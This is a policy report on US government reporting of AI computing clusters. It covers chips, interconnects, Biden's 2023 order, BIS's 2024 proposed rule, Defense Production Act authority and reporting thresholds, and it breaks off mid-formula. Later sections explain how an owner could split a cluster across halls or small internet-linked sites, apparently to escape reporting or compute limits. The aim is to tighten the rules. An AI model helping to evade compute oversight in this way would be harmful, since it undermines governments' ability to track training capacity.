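# Reporting on AI computing clusters for national security: chips, interconnects, power and expansion plans

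## What a cluster report is, and how the United States came to ask for one

An AI computing cluster is a large group of specialised processors joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one task together. AI companies use clusters to train models and then to run the finished models for users. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers by passing enormous amounts of data through it. A cluster report is a filing in which the owner or operator of a cluster describes it to a government. The shortest version covers only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A fuller one would add the chips, network links, power supply and the owner's expansion plans.

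The United States tried to set up general reporting of this kind between October 2023 and January 2025. President Joe Biden ordered it, the Commerce Department ran one survey and proposed a permanent rule, and President Donald Trump revoked the order before the rule became final. The proposed rule included surprisingly little about hardware.

### The parts of a cluster

The main part of a cluster is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits easily into small pieces, and an accelerator works on thousands of them at once. Manufacturers rate a chip in operations per second (OP/s). This rating is a theoretical peak that real work does not reach, and it is higher when each number takes up fewer bits. The B200, which the US chip company Nvidia announced in 2024, peaks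 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ OP/s on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that on 8-bit ones. It also has about 180 gigabytes of fast memory, which must hold the model, or a slice of it, while the chip works.

Builders commonly put eight B200s in one server, together with ordinary processors, storage and network cards. Links inside the server let each chip send data to its neighbours at about 7,200 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Data travel between servers over cables and switches, at much lower rates. Engineers use the term "interconnect" for all of these links, from those inside a server to the fibre between buildings.

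The interconnect matters because chips must exchange results repeatedly during training. Each chip takes a share of a batch of data and works out how the model's numbers should change. The chips then average their results, so that every copy of the model is the same again, and start on the next batch. A training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers also split the model across chips, which then have to swap intermediate results within each cycle. On a slow network, expensive chips sit idle in every cycle. Two sites with the same number of chips can therefore differ a good deal in what they can train, and 50,000 chips in unconnected rooms are not a single cluster.

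A B200 can draw about 1,000 watts of power, nearly all of which becomes heat that fans or liquid cooling must remove. The site needs a grid connection or its own generators, plus transformers and a backup supply, and these can take longer to get than the chips.

### An example cluster

The example cluster is invented to make rules and sums easier to test. It has 50,000 B200 chips on one campus, with 400 Gbit/s of network per chip between servers. With eight chips per server, it has 6,250 servers. The chips' combined peak on 16-bit numbers is 50,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰ OP/s. They draw up to 50 megawatts, excluding the rest of the server equipment and the cooling. Each chip can send data to another chip in its own server 18 times faster than to a chip elsewhere on the campus.

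Large training runs get well under a cluster's theoretical peak. At an assumed 40% of peak, the example cluster would perform 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 2.2 million seconds, or 26 days. The same run on a cluster a tenth the size, or a run ten times as large on the example cluster, would take more than eight months. A developer with a small cluster could wait that long, but few would choose to when competitors release new models every few months, so a cluster's size limits what its owner can train in practice.

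Running a finished model can take far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training sets) needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Six B200s could just about hold it, and one eight-chip server could hold it with some room to spare. The example cluster could run about 6,250 copies at once. When a cluster is used to run a model, its size mostly determines how many people or automated agents the model can serve at the same time. A government could therefore learn a lot from a register of large clusters about who can train leading models or offer them to millions of people, but very little about who might run a copied or stolen model on a few machines.

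In January 2025 Tarun Chhabra, then a White House technology and security official, forecast that by around 2028 leading developers would want data centres of up to five gigawatts for training (PBS, *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure*). Five gigawatts is a hundred times what the chips in the example cluster draw.

### The 2023 order and the first survey

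Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2(a)(ii) (Federal Register, 2023), he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies, individuals and any other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power. For the example cluster, the filing would need only an address and the figure 1.1 × 10²⁰ OP/s, which means little unless the owner adds the number format.

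The preceding clause required much more reporting from developers of the most capable models. The order calls these "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models, with tens of billions of parameters or more, that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Their developers had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights (the parameters in file form), explain how they protected both, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or do something dangerous. Biden set interim thresholds and left it to the Commerce Secretary, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to decide how large a cluster had to be to require reporting.

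The cluster clause did not cover who rents the machines. In section 4.2(c), Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The government would learn of a US renter only if the renter had to report as the developer of a large enough model.

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting. On day 88, 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys the industries that supply the military, sent out a mandatory survey. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the plan at a Stanford event. *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a short note on her remarks from the law firm Akin, is about models, specifically the computing power that goes into them, their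 data and their safety tests. Consistent with that, BIS later wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that it had surveyed companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". A cloud company that owned the example cluster but rented all of it out and trained no models itself would not obviously have been on the list.

Some information about clusters did come in. Three days after the survey went out, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that developers now had to report large clusters as well as safety tests. A White House fact sheet from about a year after the order, in the archive of the American Presidency Project, states that companies had by then notified Commerce of the large clusters they possessed. Both documents are an administration's account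 of its own achievements, and the survey answers are confidential by law, so outsiders cannot tell how many clusters BIS learned of, or whether it heard from any owner that was not also a developer.

### The 2024 proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a permanent version of the January survey on 9 September 2024 and published it two days later, with a month for public comment. The press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the January exercise a "pilot survey" and described the new requirement as one for leading AI developers and cloud providers. That scope would have closed the gap in the survey's mailing list.

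The proposal would have added § 702.7 to the regulations for BIS's industrial base surveys, which are compulsory questionnaires about whether domestic industry can supply what the national defence needs. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would need the most capable AI models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the necessary hardware, so that it could stimulate development if there were too few. On this reasoning, a cluster report measures industrial capacity.

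BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies would exceed its thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 filers, that is about 333 hours each per year, or about 83 hours a quarter.

Four times a year, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company would start the process by emailing BIS about any "applicable activities" planned for the following six months. The two applicable activities were conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above set levels of speed and networking. Companies that had answered the January survey would report only additions and changes.

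Suppose the example cluster belongs to a cloud company that expects to take possession of it on 1 September. The company's 15 April notice must include the cluster because it covers plans up to 15 October. BIS then sends questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them all. The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send them. If BIS sends the questions on 1 May, the answers are due on 31 May, three months before the company expects to have the cluster. If BIS finds the answers incomplete, the company has 14 days from BIS's notice to resubmit, and another 14 each time the new version is still incomplete. If BIS only wants something clarified, the company has seven days to respond, but in that case it may ask for an extension.

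The company also includes the cluster in its July and October notices, because BIS wanted to hear about the quarter just ended as well as the six months ahead. After that, if the company plans no other cluster and no very large training run, it sends a quarterly affirmation that it has nothing to report. It may stop after seven consecutive affirmations, until it has something new to report. Here the seventh is due 21 months after the October notice. Requiring seven affirmations would have made it hard for a company to drop out of the reporting system between large projects.

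Biden's order applied to anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the proposed regulation applied to anyone "coming into possession" of one. Under a literal reading, an owner whose cluster was already running before the rule took effect, and who had no plans to expand it, might have had nothing to report. BIS probably did not intend this, since its explanatory text also referred to companies that "have developed" such clusters. Still, a filer's lawyers would have found the gap, and a final rule would have needed to close it.

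### What BIS planned to ask

The email notice would have told BIS little more than that a cluster was coming. Everything else depended on the follow-up questions, and the proposal lists the topics that these "must address, but may not be limited to". The clean copy of the rule in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, shows four:

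- activities to train or develop dual-use foundation models, with the physical and cyber protections around the training;
- who owns and possesses the weights of those models, and how they protect them;
- the results of red-team tests, and any measures the company took to meet safety objectives;
- other information on the safety and reliability of the models, "or activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

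These topics repeat, almost word for word, what Biden had ordered model developers to report. The list omits chip inventories, interconnect details and power supply. It also omits location and total computing power, which the order required every cluster owner to report. BIS restated that requirement in its explanatory text but left it out of the list. The cloud company in the example had no model of its own, so it would have had nothing to report on the first three topics.

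BIS could still have asked about hardware. The words "may not be limited to" leave the list of topics open, and a very large cluster is arguably itself an activity of national security concern under the last topic. The agency's industrial base surveys also usually cover supply chains, production and investment, and it planned to run the AI reports under the existing paperwork approval for those surveys. Asking how many B200s a company had, and when the next batch would arrive, would have been consistent with those surveys.

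But an open list is a weak basis for an inventory. Companies could not have known in advance which hardware records to keep or in what form, and BIS could have changed its questions from one quarter or one company to the next, making the answers hard to add up. BIS invited comments on every aspect of the proposal, but it expressed special interest only in the quarterly schedule, the collection and storage of the data, and the thresholds, not in the choice of hardware facts.

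### The revocation and what remains

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter from President Trump to the Speaker of the House, reports that Executive Order 14148 of 20 January 2025 revoked Executive Order 14110. BIS had based its proposal on both the revoked order and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information for the national defence. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information but did not change the Act.

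BIS does not appear to have finished the rule or formally withdrawn it. On 20 July 2026, the part on industrial base surveys in the online Code of Federal Regulations, eCFR's *Title 15*, still ended at § 702.6. The rule would have put the AI reporting requirements in the next section.

As of December 2026, the United States has no general federal inventory of AI clusters, only several partial collections made for different purposes. Energy agencies survey data centres about their electricity use, and export-control officials gather reports on some of the American chips that go abroad. The newest of these requirements took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for companies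 with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. That exception applies only if the exporter, or whoever else transfers the chips, reports the shipment, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American company that builds the example cluster in Ohio therefore has no general duty to tell the federal government about it. If the same company wants to receive the same 50,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence, its supplier must file a report.

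## Choosing the legal authority to demand the data

A government that wants reliable cluster reports needs a law that obliges owners to answer. In the United States, the main candidate is still section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which BIS used for both the January 2024 survey and the rule it proposed that year. As of 5 December 2026, the section is in force, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It supports a periodic survey of large clusters fairly well but is a weaker basis for the open-ended quarterly reporting in the proposed rule.

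### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), as amended (50 U.S.C. 4555), lets the President collect information from "any person", a term that includes companies and state agencies. The President may require reports, order people to keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The President can do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so BIS did not have to make a rule before sending its questionnaire in January 2024. BIS could ask the owner of the example cluster how many B200s it has installed, tell it to keep its delivery records, and send an inspector to count the servers.

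The information has to be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. This standard is easy to meet, because the President decides what satisfies it. Congress also expressly included studies of whether US industry can support the national defence, such as BIS's industrial base surveys.

Before the government asks anything, however, a competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. The government must also make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. Energy agencies survey some data centres, and if one of them had reliable figures for the example campus's electricity use, BIS would have trouble justifying the same question. It could still ask for a chip count, because electricity bills don't show how many chips a campus has.

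If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Wilfully failing to file a required report is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is less than the price of one B200, so it would do little to deter a company that owns 50,000 of them. A contempt order or the prosecution of an executive would be a stronger deterrent.

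President Barack Obama delegated these powers to the heads of agencies, including the Secretary of Commerce, in Executive Order 13603 of March 2012. BIS uses them under part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which requires companies to answer its surveys. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he left both the delegation and part 702 in place. BIS could therefore send cluster owners a new mandatory survey without a new presidential order on AI.

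### Whether commercial clusters concern the national defence

Critics of the 2024 proposal argued that Congress passed the DPA to keep the armed forces supplied, and that BIS was stretching it to cover commercial models and data centres with no military customers. BIS answered that defence suppliers will depend on AI.

In section 702(14), the U.S. Congress defined "national defense" as "programs for military and energy production or construction", certain aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". The term also includes some emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The definition does not mention AI or computing. A cluster that trains models for a missile manufacturer is clearly directly related to military production, but one that runs a consumer chatbot is not, at least while it does nothing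 else. BIS includes the chatbot cluster by reasoning that defence products will need AI models and that the cluster could train them. A critic could argue that this connection is too indirect to meet the definition.

But BIS can question an owner that does no defence work. An industry study is meant to find out what industry could do for the national defence, and that includes plants now making something else. A study of tank production would sensibly count car factories. Likewise, a cloud company could rent 50,000 B200s to advertisers in June and to a military contractor in July. Congress took a similar view in the Act's opening findings, which tie the industrial capacity behind military production to the competitiveness of the whole economy.

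The "United States industrial base" in section 705 is probably not limited to what the Act calls the "domestic industrial base". The Act defines the latter by reference to "domestic sources", which must get substantially all the components for their government contracts from companies that do their work in the United States or Canada. A critic could argue that section 705 has the same limit, which might exclude the owner of the example cluster because many of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan. But an industrial base study could then hardly ever uncover dependence on foreign parts, which is one of the best reasons to do one. Congress also used a different phrase in section 705 and allowed questions to anyone.

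In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the broader complaint that administrations of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". Grabow was criticising subsidies, but the same definition governs surveys. Congress itself made some of the expansion, adding emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), an overview by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. Objecting to the Act's breadth therefore doesn't require concluding that BIS exceeded it.

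BIS has the stronger argument on hardware, because how many large clusters there are, who owns them and when more will open are questions about industrial capacity. Demanding the results of red-team tests is harder to justify. BIS could argue that the military cannot use unreliable models, but that reasoning would justify almost any question about a commercial product. Yet in 2024 BIS listed the safety questions and not the hardware ones.

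Critics have also objected that a reporting rule may compel speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Because the objection rests on the Constitution, a new statute would face it too. Its strength depends on what the rule asks. Businesses routinely give the government facts in confidence, for instance on tax returns, and a chip count or campus address is the same kind of fact. But BIS proposed asking companies what "risks" their activities pose to national security. To answer, a company would have to form and write down an opinion on a contested subject, and a court might well take a challenge to that question seriously.

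### Whether quarterly reporting is a "study"

A study normally has a question, a set of respondents and an end date. In November 2026 the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey, listed by Newsroom America, of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what is holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in the defence industry. The 2024 proposal would have had far fewer respondents, but it had no end date.

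BIS can reasonably argue that this does not matter. Under section 705, the power to collect information "includes" collecting it for industry studies, so studies are one permitted use among others. The President may also require reports and record-keeping in general. In the Act's statement of policy, Congress wrote that the agencies responsible for defence acquisition should "continuously assess" what industry can supply. BIS also has a practical reason to keep asking, because a one-off count in August would miss the example cluster if it opened in September.

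This case has gaps. If the quarterly reports are not for a study, BIS has to name another function under the Act that needs them. The statement of policy does not give anyone the power to demand information. It is also about agencies that buy for the national defence, and such buying is not Commerce's main business. The hardest condition to meet is that an official must define an inquiry's scope and purpose before it begins. BIS can hardly have defined the scope of its questionnaire, because the topics "may not be limited to" the ones it has listed.

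No court has ruled on any of this for AI clusters because BIS never finished the rule. A more defensible version would fix the questions in advance, tie each round of answers to an assessment that BIS promises to write, and end after two or three years unless BIS made a fresh case for continuing. Each quarterly report would then supply data for a defined study. If BIS collected the same answers indefinitely and never analysed them, it would be keeping a register, which Congress did not mention in section 705.

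To make a standing rule of this kind, BIS would have to follow section 709, which requires it to publish a proposal, take comments for at least 30 days and answer them in writing when it issues the final text. If "urgent and compelling circumstances" make this impracticable, it can issue a temporary rule first and take comments afterwards. BIS could in principle finish the 2024 proposal, which has already been through a comment period, but it would first have to remove the parts that rest on Biden's revoked order.

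### Whether section 705 is in force

Congress has never made the DPA's main powers permanent. It has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and the latest renewals have been short. Most of the powers expired on 30 September 2025 and stayed lapsed into November. Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025, the annual defence bill extended them again to 30 September 2026, according to the report's 2026 edition.

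Section 2004 of a stopgap spending act set the current date by replacing 30 September with 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The House cleared the act on 1 September and it became law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

It is less clear what would happen on 12 December if Congress did nothing. Under section 705, the President keeps the power to collect information while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter", which would mean until December 2028. But section 705 is part of title VII, and section 717 ends that title on the expiry date, except for sections 707, 708 and 721.

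The government and a reluctant company would both have a reasonable case on whether section 705 remains in force for the two extra years. If it does not, the phrase providing for those years has no effect. Section 706, also in title VII, has a clause preserving prosecutions for offences committed before the Act's powers end, and that clause would likewise have no effect if it expired with those powers. On the other side, Congress exempted three sections of title VII from expiry by number, and section 705 was not one of them. The Congressional Research Service also omits section 705 from its list of provisions that outlast the expiry date.

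Suppose BIS sent the owner of the example cluster a survey on 1 December 2026, with answers due on 31 December, and the Act lapsed in between. If the two-year clause applies, the owner must still answer. If it does not, the power ends before the owner has missed the deadline, and there is no offence to prosecute. For a single survey, BIS can avoid this problem by setting the deadline before the Act expires. A quarterly programme would face the problem every time Congress was late in renewing the Act.

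### What H.R. 7688 would change

The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 to report a bill for a longer renewal. The bill, H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The Congressional Research Service had found no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August. A June 2026 amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would put at least some of the same language into the next annual defence bill.

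The bill would renumber section 705 as section 305 and narrow it. Information would have to be "necessary" to enforcing or administering the Act, because the bill deletes "or appropriate, in his discretion". Information for an industry study would have to be "essential" to the study. This narrowing probably matters more for a cluster survey than any other change in the bill. BIS could still show that it needs the number, type and location of the chips to measure capacity. It would have more difficulty defending questions that are merely useful, and a company that objected could ask a court to decide what is necessary without having to overcome the President's discretion.

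The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing from $10,000 to $100,000, about the price of a few B200s. It would also bar the government from using the section to obtain sensitive personal information, which it defines broadly enough to include data whose disclosure could cause an individual substantial embarrassment or inconvenience. A cluster report has little need for such data, but the bar might apply if BIS asked for the names and backgrounds of individual employees who can access model weights.

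Under the bill, companies could challenge actions under the Act only in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit. That court's ruling on a cluster reporting dispute would apply nationwide and come fairly quickly, but no trial court would have established the facts first. The bill would also require the President to issue regulations under the Act within 360 days, and those regulations would no longer be exempt from the ordinary federal law on rulemaking. BIS could use them to set clearer terms for repeated surveys.

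The committee proposed widening the definition of "national defense" only for public health emergencies, and did not add AI or computing. It also proposed a subcommittee on emerging technology, within the interagency committee that oversees the DPA, to look at fields including AI and semiconductors. That subcommittee would be an obvious reader of a report on AI computing clusters.

### A new statute or a voluntary commitment

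A purpose-built statute could settle most of these questions. Congress could require reports on large clusters, list the fields, set penalties high enough to matter to a large company, and set no expiry date. It could also define how far the duty extends abroad. The Defense Production Act applies to the United States and its territories and possessions. The Bureau of Industry and Security can probably ask an American company for records about its foreign sites, but it would struggle to compel a foreign owner with no American presence. A new law could at least settle whether American companies must report on their foreign sites. Export-control rules already provide another way to learn about some American chips in foreign hands.

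Such a law would be hard to pass. Congress has spent more than a year extending the existing Act a few months at a time, although the committee voted unanimously for a longer renewal. It would be easier to add a sentence on computing capacity to a bill that already amends section 705. The sentence might authorise "periodic reports on large computing facilities" as a form of industry study, which would answer the main textual objection to quarterly reporting. It would still expire with the rest of the section.

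Voluntary commitments are faster because they don't require legislation. The most prominent current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these steps involves reporting on computing clusters to the government. An auditor might well examine a company's hardware, but that would not give the government an inventory.

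The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. If the White House asked the same six for cluster data, it would hear from several of the largest users of AI chips and from their main supplier, but not from Amazon or Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud businesses. A company could leave out an embarrassing site or stop reporting without breaking any law, and the White House could end the arrangement whenever it wanted.

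The DPA has its own voluntary route, which does not expire. Under section 708, the President can bring companies together to make voluntary agreements after finding a possible direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes. Trump made a finding in those words in June 2026, in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Companies that act within an approved and supervised agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. This defence would be valuable if the government wanted rival cloud companies to compare their plans for buying chips and power, which their lawyers would otherwise probably forbid. Companies would not need it to send their figures to BIS separately.

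## Deciding which clusters must report

Under any of these laws, the government has to decide how large a cluster must be before its owner has to file. Under BIS's 2024 proposal, a cluster had to meet two tests. Its chips needed a combined theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (OP/s) "for AI training, without sparsity", and a network of more than 300 Gbit/s had to connect its machines. The example cluster, at 1.1 × 10²⁰ OP/s and 400 Gbit/s, passes both. But it passes the speed test only narrowly, and BIS left enough undefined that an owner with somewhat fewer chips could argue that its cluster was above or below that threshold.

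### What counts as an operation

Theoretical peak performance is a convenient measure for a reporting rule because an owner can calculate it from the chip count and a data sheet before the site opens, though no cluster reaches that peak in practice.

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. AI chips mostly multiply a pair of numbers and add the result to a running total. In a note to the proposed rule, BIS specified that this "multiply-accumulate" counts as two operations (Federal Register). If it counted as one, the example cluster's rating would fall to 5.6 × 10¹⁹ OP/s and its owner would not have to report. Chip makers already count it as two, so owners should use the published rates without doubling them.

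Sparsity is a shortcut for tables of numbers that contain many zeros. If half of the entries are zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip them, which doubles its theoretical speed. Developers rarely train large models this way, and BIS excluded it, but Biden's order did not. An owner therefore needs the "dense" rate, which is easy to get wrong because documents list the rates differently. For a server with eight B200s, NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) lists "72 | 36" petaFLOPS on 8-bit numbers, one petaFLOPS being 10¹⁵ operations per second. According to a footnote in the copy from NVIDIA (2025), the sparse figure comes first. The server maker Lenovo Press uses the opposite order. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, a carbon-footprint document for the eight-chip board, lists only the sparse figure for each format. An owner who relied on it would overstate the cluster's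 speed by a factor of two.

Chips with the same name can also differ in speed. In its usual eight-chip server, a B200 does 2.25 × 10¹⁵ dense operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Lockwood's technical notes list 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for the version in Nvidia's GB200 product, where the chip can draw 1,200 watts instead of 1,000. A site with 42,000 chips would be over the threshold if they were the GB200 version but under it if they were the ordinary one.

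### Why the rule must name a number format

BIS did not say how many bits the numbers should have. This omission matters more than any of the details above, because a B200's speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. The dense rates below come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, which match Nvidia's data sheet for the two shorter formats.

| Number format | Dense OP/s per B200 | B200s needed for 10²⁰ OP/s | Example cluster's peak, OP/s |
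|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | about 44,400 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 22,200 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 4-bit | 9 × 10¹⁵ | about 11,100 | 4.5 × 10²⁰ |

An owner of 30,000 B200s would be well below the threshold at 16 bits and well above it at 8.

The words "for AI training" narrow the choice of number format a little. They rule out the 64-bit arithmetic of scientific simulation, at which it would take 2.7 million B200s to reach 10²⁰ OP/s. But developers train with both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and researchers have also trained models with 4-bit numbers, which SemiAnalysis describes as mainstream for serving finished models. Read literally, a theoretical maximum for training means the speed in the fastest format in which training is possible. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold would then halve whenever researchers learned to train with numbers half as long,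 even if BIS left the rule unchanged.

Export-control officials avoid most of this problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak dense performance, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. For the B200 this is 2,250 × 16, 4,500 × 8 or 9,000 × 4, all of which equal 36,000. If the results differ, the highest one counts, so the TPP of a chip built to be unusually fast at 4 bits is based on its 4-bit speed.

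TPP also makes it easy to add up different chips. An H100, the main Nvidia chip before the B200, has a TPP of about 15,840. A site with 20,000 B200s and 60,000 H100s has a total TPP of 1.67 billion, with 720 million from the B200s and 950 million from the H100s.

BIS would still have to choose a number format once, when converting its threshold to TPP, but after that every owner would do the same calculation. The threshold of 10²⁰ OP/s is 100 million trillion operations per second. Multiplying the 100 million by 16 bits gives 1.6 billion TPP, while using 8 bits gives 800 million. The 16-bit version is probably better because it is least likely to bring in companies that BIS did not have in mind in 2024.

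### Why export controls use a lower threshold

The export rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million TPP, about 1/133 of 1.6 billion. Morrison Foerster explain that exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing more than that amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Twelve million TPP is about 333 B200s, or 42 servers. The example cluster has 150 times the threshold.

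The thresholds differ partly because the rules count different things. BIS's 2024 test applied to the whole cluster, whoever used it, while the export threshold applies only to the computing that these customers receive. The rules also have different aims, and the 2024 threshold was meant to identify sites that can train the largest models. At 40% of its peak, a cluster of exactly 10²⁰ OP/s would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, the proposal's threshold for models, in 29 days. The same run would take more than ten years on 333 B200s.

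*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the export rule as a way to stop customers from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. For a customer doing this, 333 chips are a lot. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024 that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, in roughly four months. A customer could also rent 300 chips from each of several providers, which is a reason to set the threshold low.

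BIS has set an even lower threshold. Under one licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, most of which BIS has since rescinded, exporters had to notify the agency before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, according to a summary on JD Supra. That is equivalent to 89 B200s. This threshold makes sense for tracking individual shipments abroad, but a domestic register that used it would include anyone with a dozen servers.

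### How an owner could split a cluster

The network test separates a cluster from a warehouse of unrelated machines. "Transitively connected" means that two machines belong to the same set if a chain of fast enough links joins them. If server A has a fast link to server B, and B has one to C, all three count together, even if A and C have no direct link. Without the word "transitively", an owner could argue that the machines in a large cluster don't count together because no server has a cable to every other one.

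The network test in Biden's order required machines to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and connected at over 100 Gbit/s (Federal Register). BIS dropped the single-data-centre requirement and tripled the speed threshold. The table applies both versions to 50,000 B200s, with performance measured at 16-bit precision.

| Layout | Biden's order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One hall, 400 Gbit/s links | Report | Report |
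| One hall, 200 Gbit/s links | Report | Probably no report |
| Two equal halls in one building, with a 200 Gbit/s link between them | Report | No report |
| Two equal sites in different cities, with a 400 Gbit/s link between them | No report | Probably report |

The third layout is the easiest way to avoid reporting under the proposal. Each of the two halls has 25,000 chips and a peak of 5.6 × 10¹⁹ OP/s, and the link between them is too slow to join them into one set. If BIS counted at 8 bits, each hall would have a peak of 1.1 × 10²⁰ OP/s and the owner would have to report it. To avoid reporting, the owner would then need to split the cluster across three halls, or five if BIS counted at 4 bits.

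The two uncertain answers in the table come from imprecise drafting. BIS did not specify whether the 300 Gbit/s threshold applies to each link or to all of a machine's links together, so it is unclear whether a server with eight 200 Gbit/s ports, which can send 1,600 Gbit/s in total, counts. Similarly, an owner could connect two halls with a hundred 200 Gbit/s cables and argue that none of them is fast enough to count. The two-city case is uncertain because the regulatory text refers to "data center networking", and an owner might argue that this does not include a fibre between cities. BIS could settle both points by counting the total capacity between any two parts of a cluster, over any distance.

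A slow link between halls makes training less efficient. If two halls each train their own copy of a trillion-parameter model and exchange changes at two bytes per parameter, each must send 16,000 gigabits, which takes 53 seconds at 300 Gbit/s. If a training cycle takes ten seconds, exchanging changes after every cycle would leave the chips idle most of the time. Exchanging them after every 50 cycles would add only about a tenth to the running time, but the copies would drift apart between exchanges and learn a little less efficiently.

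Hardly any company would accept even that loss to avoid a report. A tenth of the example cluster is 5,000 chips, worth $150 million at an assumed $30,000 each. By comparison, BIS's figures imply at most a few hundred hours of paperwork a year for each company if 15 companies file. The more likely problem is that a company spreads its chips over several sites for ordinary reasons, such as electricity supply, and none of the sites has to report.

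The November 2026 export rule has a better test for which sites to count together. It combines "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a whole. The test sets no minimum connection speed, so an owner cannot escape it by fitting slower cables, but it is vaguer, and two honest companies might read it differently. A domestic rule could instead add up all the chips one owner controls and require a one-line entry for each site once the total passes 1.6 billion TPP. Some owners of many small, unrelated sites would then have to list machines that never work together.

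### Training across many small sites

Some developers might have a stronger reason to split, for instance if the law limited what they could train. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how far such a developer could go. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict limits on advanced AI. The paper takes its size limit from a proposed international agreement that would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to register. Seven B200s are just below that limit, and a standard server with eight is above it.

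In Rahman's simulation, a developer keeps every site below the limit, connects the sites over ordinary internet lines of 0.1 Gbit/s, and has up to 740 days to train a model. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains its own complete copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then exchange heavily compressed summaries of their changes, average them and resume training. Researchers call this family of methods DiLoCo, for distributed low-communication training.

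The simulator discounts the operations that the chips perform, C, in two stages:

C(quality) = C × η × χ

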